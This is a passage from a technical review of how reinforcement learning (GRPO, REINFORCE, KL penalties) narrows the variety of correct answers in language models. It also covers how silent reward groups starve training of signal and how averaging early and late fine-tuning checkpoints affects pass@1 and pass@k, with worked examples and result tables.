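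When right answers earn equal rewards, the divergence that Sinha and colleagues describe as exponential slows down, because the advantage of a right answer equals the remaining probability of a wrong one, which training drives towards 0. Suppose two right answers start with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one with 0.4. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the right answers grows from 2:1 to about 8:1 by the time the wrong answer's probability falls to 1 percent, and to about 23:1 when it reaches 0.1 percent. A training run of ordinary length may therefore stop well before the model reaches a single strategy.

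Dang and colleagues' proof of the theorem also has a gap. They show that the expected odds in favour of the leading arm grow, then assume that the expected odds against it shrink, which doesn't follow. The conclusion is still plausible for GRPO, because every informative group favours the leading strategy on average. With REINFORCE, that tendency weakens as wrong answers disappear, and chance draws can still change which good arm is ahead.

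### What a penalty for moving away can preserve

Many reinforcement learning setups subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy p and the starting policy p⁰:

KL(p‖p⁰) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p⁰_i).

The penalty is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Dang and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if REINFORCE with this penalty converges, the probabilities of the good arms end up in the same proportions as at the start.

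The reason is visible in the policy that maximises reward minus penalty. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, its probabilities are proportional to

p⁰_i · e^(r_i/β),

where r_i is the reward of answer i. All right answers have r = 1, so the formula multiplies them by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them alone. With β = 0.25 and the earlier starting point of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the result is 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The wrong answer has almost vanished and the right ones are still at 2:1, compared with 8:1 at a similar error rate without the penalty.

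This gives a theoretical reason to care about how varied the model is when reinforcement learning begins. If SFT has left one correct method 99 times as probable as another, training with the penalty keeps the ratio at 99:1 and training without it tends to make the ratio more extreme, so neither restores the rarer method. The theorem assumes that training converges, and it does not cover GRPO.

It also relies on the good arms having exactly the same reward. Real strategies succeed at different rates, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty cannot, in general, prevent concentration in that case. When the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best one. In the formula above, two strategies that start out equally probable and succeed 90 and 50 percent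 of the time end up with probabilities in the ratio e^(0.4/β), which is about 55:1 for β = 0.1.

Dymetman shows that the guarantee can also fail when the model cannot represent the ideal policy. His example uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy in the example chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot match the last token directly to the first. With β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. With β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on just one of them. The ideal policy would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. A large language model is much less restricted, but memorising one solution may still be easier for it than keeping many in fixed proportions.

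A KL penalty strong enough to preserve variety can also stop the model from learning the task, and tests on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, show that the outcome depends heavily on the starting policy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with a replay method, which keeps training on correct solutions found earlier in the run. On a task called PantryPlan, where the starting policy was already varied (0.91 on the paper's diversity score), a penalty with β = 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93 and reached a pass@8 of 0.825. Replay had a diversity of 0.56 and a pass@8 of 0.797. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty gave somewhat higher diversity than replay (0.10 against 0.04) but held pass@8 down to 0.207, against 0.816 for replay.

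### What a bandit leaves out

In the bandit, losing all but one good arm doesn't lower pass@k, because the remaining arm always gives a reward and pass@1 and pass@k both reach 1. The theorems therefore don't explain a fall in pass@k by themselves. They describe how a model loses alternative strategies on a problem it can solve, which matters only if it needs those strategies elsewhere.

Lochab and colleagues make this step explicit with another theorem. If an unknown set of strategies, up to a given number, stops working, the policy that retains the most success in the worst case spreads its probability evenly over all the strategies that worked before. A policy concentrated on one strategy could lose all its success. They changed GRPO to favour underrepresented correct answers and tested it on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Pass@64 on the 2024 AIME improved by up to 10 percentage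 points. This is evidence that variety among correct answers helps on unseen problems, though the test has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three of them.

A language model also uses one set of weights for all problems, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another, which cannot happen in a bandit with a single problem. Barakat and colleagues call two problems negatively interfering when a small step that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. They mainly study why training directly for pass@k can reduce pass@1, and they show that it does when the gradients of the two measures, each averaged over all problems, point in opposing directions. This condition is symmetric, so a small gradient step that raises average pass@1 will then lower pass@k. The gradients oppose each other when the rarely solved problems, which carry most of the weight in pass@k, are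 mostly ones that the pass@1 update makes worse.

The bandit also treats a whole answer as one choice. Real answers have hundreds or thousands of tokens, many of them shared between strategies, so rewarding one strategy can raise the probability of a related one that was not in the group. This could slow the concentration that the theorems predict. The theorems also do not estimate how fast concentration would happen in a large model.

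### Groups that carry no signal

Variety among right answers is irrelevant if a group contains no right answer at all. The GRPO signal for a problem depends on how its rewards vary within the group, and Aphale and Liu derive the expected amount. Suppose a group has G answers, each correct with probability ρ, and let m be the share that turn out correct. Because every reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the rewards in the group is m(1 − m). The average of m over many groups is ρ, and the average of m² is ρ² + ρ(1 − ρ)/G. Subtracting one from the other gives

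expected reward variance = ρ(1 − ρ)(G − 1)/G.

For G = 8, this is 0.219 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.042 at ρ = 0.05. It is 0 only if the model always or never succeeds.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which partly makes up for low variance. Bay and Yearick show that the resulting update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones and has a length equal to that standard deviation. With four right answers out of eight the length is 0.50, and with one it is still 0.33. A rare success therefore produces a fairly large update when it appears. The greater loss of signal comes from silent groups, whose identical rewards make that length 0. (If training includes a KL penalty, these groups still produce an update, but it only pulls the model back towards its starting point.)

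For groups of at least three, the probability of a silent group, (1 − ρ)^G + ρ^G, falls steadily from 1 at ρ = 0 to a minimum at ρ = 0.5, crossing one half exactly once on the way. Aphale and Liu call the value of ρ at this crossing p*(G). When ρ is below p*(G), most groups on a problem are silent.

| Group size G | p*(G) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 |
| 8 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 0.042 |
| 32 | 0.021 |

For large groups p*(G) is close to 0.69/G, so doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold. A problem with ρ = 0.001 would need groups of nearly 700 answers for half the groups to contain a success.

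Pass@G is the chance that a group of G sampled answers contains a right one, averaged over problems. The expected share of all-wrong groups is therefore exactly 1 − pass@G, if pass@G is measured on the training problems with the sampling settings used in reinforcement learning. Pass@8 on a separate benchmark, or at another temperature, is only a proxy for this value.

For models A and B with groups of eight:

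| Share of groups | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0.4% | 40.0% |
| All right | 0.4% | 25.8% |
| Silent in total | 0.8% | 65.8% |

B has the higher pass@1, but about two thirds of its groups carry no signal, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of A's. The groups in which every answer is correct come from problems that B already solves nine times in ten, so it has little left to learn from them. But B also gets no signal from the groups in which every answer is wrong, and those come from the problems where it could gain the most.

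Putting B's average pass@1 of 0.54 into the formula would predict only 0.9 percent silent groups. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that this shortcut never overstates the true share. The formula is convex in ρ, so by Jensen's inequality its average over problems is at least its value at the average ρ. Most groups of eight must therefore be silent if average pass@1 on the training problems is below p*(8), which is 0.083, but most may still be silent if the average is above it, as with B. Aphale and Liu define ρ separately for each problem, but they use average pass@1 on a set of test problems to check the threshold against their runs, one of which crossed it during reinforcement learning. Their figures for silent groups are thus estimates that ignore differences in difficulty.

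The error can be large in real training runs. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K using a GRPO variant with groups of four. Of 800 logged groups, 54.75 percent were all wrong and 14.5 percent all right, so 69 percent were silent. A prediction based on the model's starting accuracy of about 25 percent would have been 32 percent. By the identity above, the all-wrong share means the model's pass@4 on its training problems averaged about 45 percent over the run.

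*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen2.5 models. About 65 percent of groups were silent, compared with the 9 to 10 percent expected from the average reward. Differences in problem difficulty explain some of this gap, but the program that checks the answers may also make the same mistake on every answer in a group. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run on MATH, with groups of eight, in which the silent share rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late in training. These figures don't separate all-wrong groups from all-right ones, so the rise could reflect either lost coverage or problems the model had mastered.

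Nie and colleagues also tested whether silent groups hold learning back. Instead of comparing each answer with the group's average, they gave every right answer a fixed score of +1 and every wrong answer −1, so that training on an all-wrong group still makes its answers less probable. On average, the updates from such groups then raise pass@G. With groups of four, accuracy on the GSM8K test started at 25.5 percent and after 200 steps reached 73.8 percent with the fixed score and 28.4 percent with the usual method. With groups of eight, which are less often silent, it reached 85.8 percent with the fixed score and 81.7 percent with the usual method.

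Most models would likely gain less than this. A 9-billion-parameter model that solves only a quarter of grade-school problems is probably losing many points to the format or length of its answers, which training can correct quickly. In a separate analysis of pass@k, the fixed score raised pass@1 by 11.9 points and pass@100 by only 2.2, so most of the improvement came from raising the probability of answers the model could already produce.

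## Averaging early and late checkpoints: effects before reinforcement learning

Stopping fine-tuning early protects coverage but gives up some pass@1. Averaging an early checkpoint with a late one is meant to preserve both. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the averaged models had higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one. Later studies, several of which used the base model in place of the early checkpoint, report both gains and losses.

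### The original experiments

Dang and colleagues averaged checkpoints from their Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B runs, in which pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 peaked early. They took the early weights from the checkpoint after one epoch (step 171 of 1,710 for Gemma on GSM8K and step 112 of 1,120 for Qwen on MATH), not from the base model. They combined these with several later checkpoints and varied δ, the share of the early weights, from 0.1 to 0.9.

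On both GSM8K and MATH-500, the averaged model beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the early checkpoint on pass@k over a middle range of δ. Averaging therefore did more than trade one measure for the other, since a pure trade-off would mean that raising δ raised pass@k and lowered pass@1 throughout.

For the rest of the work they fixed δ at 1/2, which did reasonably well on every dataset. Pass@1 and pass@k then both kept rising as they took the late checkpoint from further into training, up to the end of the 10 epochs. Longer fine-tuning therefore did not reduce coverage as long as they averaged the early weights back in. They ran the sweep on the same tests that they used to report results, so their choice of 1/2 was not independent of those results. But Wortsman and colleagues recommended the same default for image models, which makes it less likely that the gains came from lucky tuning.

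The third test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for 5 epochs on the long OpenThoughts answers. Pass@k never fell during this run. The anchor was the checkpoint from epoch 3, where growth in pass@k began to slow. Averaging it with the final checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@k on the 2024 AIME. This is weaker evidence than the GSM8K and MATH-500 results because the AIME set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

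Dang and colleagues tested whether the higher pass@k helps when a developer has to pick one answer, using majority voting and a separate reward model that scores each solution. On MATH-500, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7 percent (apparently percentage points) better than the final checkpoint, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The growing lead suggests that the benefit came partly from coverage, not only from the higher pass@1.

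### Early stopping, temperature and other sampling methods

Instead of averaging, a developer could stop early and keep the checkpoint where pass@k peaks. In these runs, that checkpoint had a lower pass@1 than later ones, and no single checkpoint matched the averaged model on both measures.

Another option is to sample from the final checkpoint at a higher temperature. The sampler divides the logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. Dang and colleagues tested Gemma on GSM8K at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Higher temperatures raised pass@k, but no unaveraged checkpoint matched the final averaged model at any temperature tested.

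Their histograms of error rates suggest why. At T = 1.5, the last checkpoint's error rates varied less from problem to problem but were higher on average. Averaging the weights reduced both the variance and the mean error, which are the two terms in their bound on pass@k.

Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this loss of accuracy by discarding any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the likeliest token's. At T = 1.6, no min-p threshold brought pass@1 up to the best value at T = 1. Dang and colleagues suspect that every decoding method for increasing diversity gives up some accuracy. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) similarly argues that reweighting token probabilities cannot separate valid alternatives from invalid ones, so developers have to change the model itself. It proposes having the model write several different solutions to a problem, then fine-tuning it on each one as if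 it had been written independently. This raised coverage on three coding benchmarks.

Dang and colleagues also estimated how much room these samplers leave for improvement by comparing them with an oracle. The oracle is given how often the model produces each final answer, but not which answer is correct, and it guesses the k most frequent answers once each. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the right one 30 percent and another wrong one 10 percent. Two ordinary samples include the right answer with probability 0.51, while the oracle's two guesses always include it.

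| Sampling method | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.565 | 0.666 | 0.760 |
| Min-p | 0.566 | 0.668 | 0.760 |
| Oracle | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.901 |

These are the best results across checkpoints on GSM8K, for either Gemma or Qwen, after a search over temperatures and thresholds. Min-p gained almost nothing over plain sampling, and two other common methods that sample only from the most likely tokens did no better. The oracle, which takes the model's four most frequent answers, had a pass@4 of about 0.83, against 0.67 for sampling. So for many problems, the right answer was among those four but did not appear in four draws.

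The oracle is impractical for decoding because estimating how often each answer appears takes many samples, but it shows that repetition wastes a large share of the samples when few are drawn. Repetition may not explain the decline during training, though. For Qwen's last checkpoint, the oracle's pass@8 was 0.878, 0.023 below the best value in the table, and plain sampling fell by the same amount. If both sets of figures come from Qwen, some correct answers were no longer among the model's eight most frequent answers, and removing duplicates would not bring them back.

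### Results on other models

*Hindsight Merging* (Veselovsky, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of interpolation to instruction-tuned models, mixing each with a checkpoint from earlier in its training to generate more varied data. On a coding benchmark, pass@10 rose consistently across a series of models, by 20 to 50 percent in relative terms over the instruction-tuned model. This is the main evidence that the benefit extends beyond mathematics.

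Veselovsky and colleagues also report that the merged models kept strong instruction-following abilities. A related experiment shows that this may not hold for every pair of models. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the finished Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. Instruct answers directly, while Thinking first writes out long reasoning. The two were released separately and are not an early and a late checkpoint, but the researchers measured pass@k along the whole line between them. They used the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, along with IFEval, a test of instruction following.

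| Share of Thinking weights | AIME, average accuracy | AIME, pass@64 | IFEval, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 85.9 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 86.9 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 |

Most of the gain in pass@64 came as the Thinking model's share of the weights rose from 0 to 0.4, well before most of the gain in average accuracy. The mixed models also sampled from a wider range of tokens than the Instruct model, which may account for part of the early jump. At a share of 0.8, the mixture solved one more problem within 64 attempts than the Thinking model, with the same average accuracy and answers 23 percent shorter. A difference of one problem is too small to establish that the mixture has better coverage than both parents.

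Instruction following was good in both original models but fell by almost 15 points halfway between them. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to instructions that limit the length of an answer. At a share of 0.4, the average IFEval answer had grown from 1,174 to 6,492 tokens, but the model still rarely marked off its reasoning as the Thinking model does. A mixture can improve pass@k on mathematics while harming an ability that both parent models have, so developers should test other tasks besides the target one.

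WiSE-FT did less well as a baseline in a study by Zhang, Shang and colleagues, *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (September 2026). They mixed finished Qwen3 models with their base models and drew four samples per problem on six mathematics tests. The table gives averages over the six tests, calculated from their results. ETT is a decoding method that raises the temperature only at tokens where the model is uncertain.

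| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@4 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 47.9 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| ETT | 50.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 75.6 |

WiSE-FT lowered pass@1 in 10 of the 12 comparisons. It raised pass@4 in eight and lowered it in four, and each of the six largest changes amounted to one problem on a 30-problem test. This looks like the ordinary trade-off between accuracy and diversity that Dang and colleagues had avoided. Unlike them, Zhang and colleagues used the base model as the anchor, started from finished models and measured only up to k = 4, where there is less coverage to recover. They were also promoting their own method, which did better than all the baselines, so they had little reason to tune WiSE-FT carefully.

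The ETT results are also evidence against the claim that decoding must trade accuracy for diversity. ETT raised pass@4 in all 12 comparisons and pass@1 in 11. A uniform temperature disturbs tokens the model already gets right, but ETT mostly leaves them alone. So the failure of temperature and min-p in the original study does not show that every decoding method will fail.

Liu and colleagues also used the base model, averaging it equally with an EvoLM-4B model over-trained for 32 epochs of SFT and then resetting a small set of neurons to their base values. Before any reinforcement learning, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 31.7 to 18.5 percent and average accuracy over eight tests from 10.0 to 5.4 percent. Their purpose was to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so a lower starting score was not necessarily a failure. But for a developer who plans to use the model without further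 training, averaging can mean a large loss of accuracy.

Mixing in the starting checkpoint can make a model worse. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested whether it would restore knowledge that three 7-billion-parameter models had lost in later training. Even a small share of the starting weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse, while OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall. They measured accuracy on individual questions, not pass@k, so these models might still have gained coverage. But a large drop in accuracy makes that less likely, because it often means the model has stopped producing usable answers.

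Developers have also used averaging to recover other abilities. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes specialist versions that lost some of their skill with long documents because they were trained on short ones. Merging a specialist with the original model recovered much of this skill and kept what the specialist had learned. The same idea applies to restoring coverage, but the report does not test the merged models with pass@k.

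### Why the average is a working model

Researchers call two sets of weights linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them, much as accuracy stayed high between the original and fine-tuned CLIP models. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) interpolates between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version trained on animal sounds. It finds linear connectivity along a fine-tuning path and likewise attributes this to a shared portion of training. An early and a late checkpoint from the same run share all the training up to the early one.

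Dang and colleagues tested this directly by measuring pass@k at many points between the checkpoints, and found no collapse in the middle. Sharing a starting point does not guarantee this result. *MERGETUNE* (2026) describes a high loss barrier between a vision-language model and its fine-tuned version, and in Wu's interpolation, IFEval scores dip while another ability improves steadily.

Connectivity explains why averaging does no harm, but doesn't explain any gain. A path meets the definition if all its models are equally good, or if pass@1 and pass@k change gradually along it from the early checkpoint's values to the late one's.

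An average of early and late checkpoints may behave like a checkpoint from the middle of training. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) suggests this for mixtures of direct and reasoning models, where adding some of the direct model seems to roll the training back. In Dang and colleagues' runs, however, no checkpoint had both the pass@1 and the pass@k of the averaged model, so early stopping did not work as well as averaging, and the similarity can't be the whole explanation. Training follows a curved path through weight space, and the average lies on a straight line between two points on that path, so it need not resemble any checkpoint along it.

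### Shrinking the later update

Averaging can also be understood as undoing part of the fine-tuning. Let u be the change in the weights from the base model to the early checkpoint, and v the further change from there to the late one. Then

w_early = w_base + u and w_late = w_base + u + v,

and the average is

w = w_base + u + (1 − δ)v.

Averaging with the early checkpoint keeps all of the first epoch's update, u, and shrinks only the later update, v. Averaging with the base model instead gives w_base + (1 − δ)(u + v), which also shrinks the early training that taught the model the format and when to stop. This could be why pass@1 fell for Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues but rose for Dang and colleagues. The three studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and a fair test would use both anchors on the same run.

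Liu and colleagues attribute their method's success to shrinkage. After 32 epochs, a small subset of EvoLM-4B's weights had moved extremely far from their base values, and halving the update halves those distances. They report that an equal mixture recovered most of the lost token entropy, but give no pass@k for it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports related behaviour when mixing models from before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made the models overconfident, but some mixtures restored much of the lost calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and were more accurate than either parent.

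However, if the later update only made the model more confident, shrinking that update could not raise pass@1. For example, the weights of the linear classifier from the earlier mathematics grew fivefold, so the average of its early and late weights is three times the early weights.

| Weights | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.81 |

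The average falls between the early and late checkpoints on both measures, and raising the late classifier's temperature to 5/3 would have exactly the same effect. Dang and colleagues found that averaging did better than a compromise between the two checkpoints, and they could not reproduce this result by changing the temperature. The later update must therefore also have changed which answers the model preferred, in ways that averaging partly corrected.

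Restored entropy is not enough to explain merging's effect on pass@k, although Veselovsky and colleagues present it as part of what merging does. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compares base models trained to different levels of entropy. The models with the highest entropy did not have the best pass@k, and on mathematics and code the ones trained for precision did better. To help pass@k, the variety that a merged model regains has to be among good answers.

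### Averaging what the two checkpoints predict

A further explanation treats the averaged model as an approximate vote between its parents. If the logits change almost in proportion as the weights move along the line, the averaged model's logits are close to the average of the parents' logits:

z ≈ δ·z_early + (1 − δ)·z_late.

This is exact for the linear classifier and a reasonable approximation for a network when the two checkpoints are close together. Each probability is proportional to e^z, so averaging the logits multiplies powers of the probabilities:

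p_i ∝ (p_early,i)^δ · (p_late,i)^(1 − δ).

At δ = 1/2 this is the geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible answers, only the first is correct, and the two checkpoints lean towards different wrong answers.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
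| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After rescaling | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The probability of the correct answer rises to 0.625, higher than in either checkpoint. A geometric mean is high only where both values are fairly high, so a mistake that only one checkpoint makes becomes less likely. This could raise pass@1 above that of the last checkpoint.

Changing the temperature cannot do this, because it adds no information from the early model. At T = 2, the late checkpoint's probabilities become 0.44, 0.14 and 0.42, so the correct answer becomes less likely. A lower temperature would help here only because the correct answer is already the most likely. If instead both checkpoints give the correct answer a probability of 0.40, and each gives 0.55 to a different wrong answer and 0.05 to the remaining one, the correct answer ranks second in both. No temperature can change that order,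 but the rescaled geometric mean puts the correct answer first, with a probability of 0.55 against 0.23 for each wrong answer.

The same rule can restore coverage. Suppose the early checkpoint solves a problem half the time, while the late one solves it only once in a thousand attempts because it nearly always gives one wrong answer. If the early checkpoint always gives that same answer when it fails, the geometric mean gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.03. Compared with the late checkpoint, this raises pass@64 from 0.06 to 0.86 but pass@1 by only 3 points. A model could recover rare successes on many hard problems this way with little loss of accuracy on the others.

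With this much disagreement, a developer might do better to draw half the samples from each checkpoint. The early model's 32 attempts would then almost certainly solve the problem. Dang and colleagues compare the averaged model only with single checkpoints, so pooling samples from two checkpoints might match its pass@k. Pooling would not produce the gain in pass@1, because the pool's success rate is the average of the two checkpoints' rates. It would also require running two models.

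A real answer has many tokens, and the model rescales its probabilities to sum to 1 at each one. The geometric means of two sets of probabilities sum to at most 1, so rescaling never lowers them. Token-by-token averaging therefore gives a complete answer a probability at least as high as the geometric mean of its probabilities under the two parents. Rescaling raises probabilities most where the parents disagree, so an answer's probability also depends on where in the answer they disagree.

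Logit averaging also fits a detail in Wu's results. The proportion of AIME answers with explicit reasoning rose from 1.4 percent when the Thinking model's share of the merge was 0.4 to 59.6 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.6. When logits are averaged, the log odds between two options change steadily as that share increases, so the odds can change very quickly near the midpoint if each parent strongly prefers a different option.

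Weight averaging plausibly works by averaging logits in large models, but this evidence does not prove it. Averaging logits should improve both pass@1 and pass@k when the checkpoints make different errors, but other mechanisms could also produce the observed gains. A direct test would average the two checkpoints' logits at every token and check whether the resulting samples have the same pass@1 and pass@k as those from the weight-averaged model. Dang and colleagues do not report such a test, and the explanation remains untested for pass@k.

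### When averaging should fail

The explanations imply several conditions under which averaging would not help, and only some of them have evidence behind them.

Distance between the checkpoints is the best-supported explanation. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models' weights had drifted further apart than is usual in studies of merging, which would make averages on the straight line between them unreliable, but they did not test this by varying the distance. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) varies the length of training and finds that models trained for too long merge worse and that stopping early improves the result. However, it merges models trained on different tasks, which is harder than combining two stages of one run. In Dang and colleagues' runs, ten epochs of training were not too many for averaging to work.

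The direction of the updates also matters. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, merged about 2,400 pairs drawn from 70 fine-tuned CLIP models. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the better parent, both on ImageNet and on other kinds of images. Only some pairs improved on both, and their updates pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two checkpoints from one run are aligned at first because they share the early update, but later training can reduce this alignment. If later training moves the weights three times as far as the first epoch did, in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' total updates falls to 0.32. It is unknown whether alignment predicts gains in pass@k.

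Averaging should also do little when both checkpoints make the same mistakes. If the early model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the late one gives it 0.75, the averaged model will give it a probability between the two. The checkpoints could share mistakes if the anchor comes from too late in the run. In the direct-answer experiment by Chen and colleagues, further training on the easiest problems was already lowering pass@256 before the end of the first epoch, so an anchor from the end of that epoch might have lost some of the coverage it is supposed to restore.

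An anchor can be too early if fine-tuning has not yet raised the model's coverage. In the data-repetition experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, much of Olmo3-7B's gain in pass@k came from learning to finish its answers. In such cases, mixing in weights from before the model learned to finish would probably lower both pass@k and pass@1. The best anchor is likely a checkpoint that has learned to write complete answers and still solves a wide range of problems, and a developer can find one only by measuring pass@k during the run.

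## Reinforcement learning started from shorter and longer fine-tuning

Several research groups have tested whether longer SFT makes reinforcement learning less effective by running the same reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved at different points in SFT. In most of these experiments, the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 after SFT did not lead to the best final model. Very short fine-tuning also gave poor results in some experiments. In one study, a model that had nearly memorised its training data was still as trainable as before.

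### Two coding models with different results

In the most detailed experiment, Aphale and Liu ran GRPO from five checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and four of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with three random seeds for each. Every run lasted 400 steps, used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and rewarded only code that passed all the unit tests. For each model, they chose about 1,100 training problems that a checkpoint with an intermediate amount of fine-tuning had solved between 1 and 14 times in 16 attempts. This removed most problems that were hopeless or trivial at the start.

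They reused the 40 HumanEval+ problems from their SFT measurements, drawing 20 samples per problem every 50 steps during training and 128 per problem once training ended. The table shows averages over the three seeds.

| Model | SFT epochs | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
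| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.351 | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.383 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.413 | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.413 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

For Qwen, more SFT raised the starting pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187 but lowered the peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning from 0.806 to 0.481. The checkpoint with the most SFT gave the worst result with every seed.

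In the one seed that Aphale and Liu describe step by step, reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with one epoch of SFT raised pass@1 from 0.137 to about 0.3, where it stayed. It made the checkpoint with the most SFT, 5.8 epochs, much worse than it had been. That checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 0.187 to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200. Its pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then rose to 0.331 by the end.

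The measurements after training show a much smaller effect. With 128 samples per problem, pass@10 was 0.597 for the shallowest checkpoint and 0.553 for the deepest, a difference of less than two problems out of 40. The checkpoint from 1.9 epochs did best, and pass@10 was lower than before reinforcement learning at every depth. Both sets of measurements use the same 40 problems, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain why the gap is 0.325 in one and 0.044 in the other. Aphale and Liu do not explain the disagreement. The deepest checkpoint comes last in both sets, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

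For DeepSeek, however, reinforcement learning raised pass@10 slightly at all four SFT depths and left the checkpoints in the same order. The shortest SFT gave the lowest pass@10, although the differences are small.

### Why the deepest Qwen checkpoint failed

Aphale and Liu attribute the contrast to silent groups, in which all eight answers receive the same reward. Most groups of eight are silent when pass@1 is below a threshold, p*(8), of 0.083. DeepSeek's pass@1 was always more than four times this threshold. Qwen's checkpoints started at about twice the threshold, and the deepest one fell below it during training. At a pass@1 of 0.020, the formula gives 85 percent silent groups.

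This explains why the model had trouble recovering, but not why its accuracy fell. At a pass@1 of 0.187, the same formula gives only 19 percent silent groups. The true share would be higher because problems differ in difficulty, but silent groups produce no update, so they cannot by themselves make the model worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that the decline came from leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay seems far too weak for this. If they kept the SFT setting of 0.001, it would shrink the weights by less than one part in a million over 400 steps at the learning rate they used.

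Two attempts to improve results from the deepest checkpoint also failed, each tried at one strength with one seed. The first added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. With the penalty, peak pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461 for the deepest checkpoint and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the shallowest. Aphale and Liu did not tune β, so a different strength might work, although a KL penalty does not restore methods that the SFT checkpoint has already lost.

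The second attempt used label smoothing, which trains the model to put some probability on every token instead of only on the one in the example. Applied to the deepest checkpoint, it more than tripled pass@1 before reinforcement learning, to 0.600, the highest of any Qwen model in the study. But peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 0.214, the lowest of all. Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens and so makes correct answers less likely, but that does not fit the rise in pass@1.

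A pass@1 of 0.600 implies a pass@10 of at least 0.600, so this model also lost most of its ability during reinforcement learning. By the formula, under 2 percent of groups were silent at the start. This suggests that reinforcement learning was unstable for some checkpoints for a reason other than a shortage of groups with mixed rewards.

### Mathematics models

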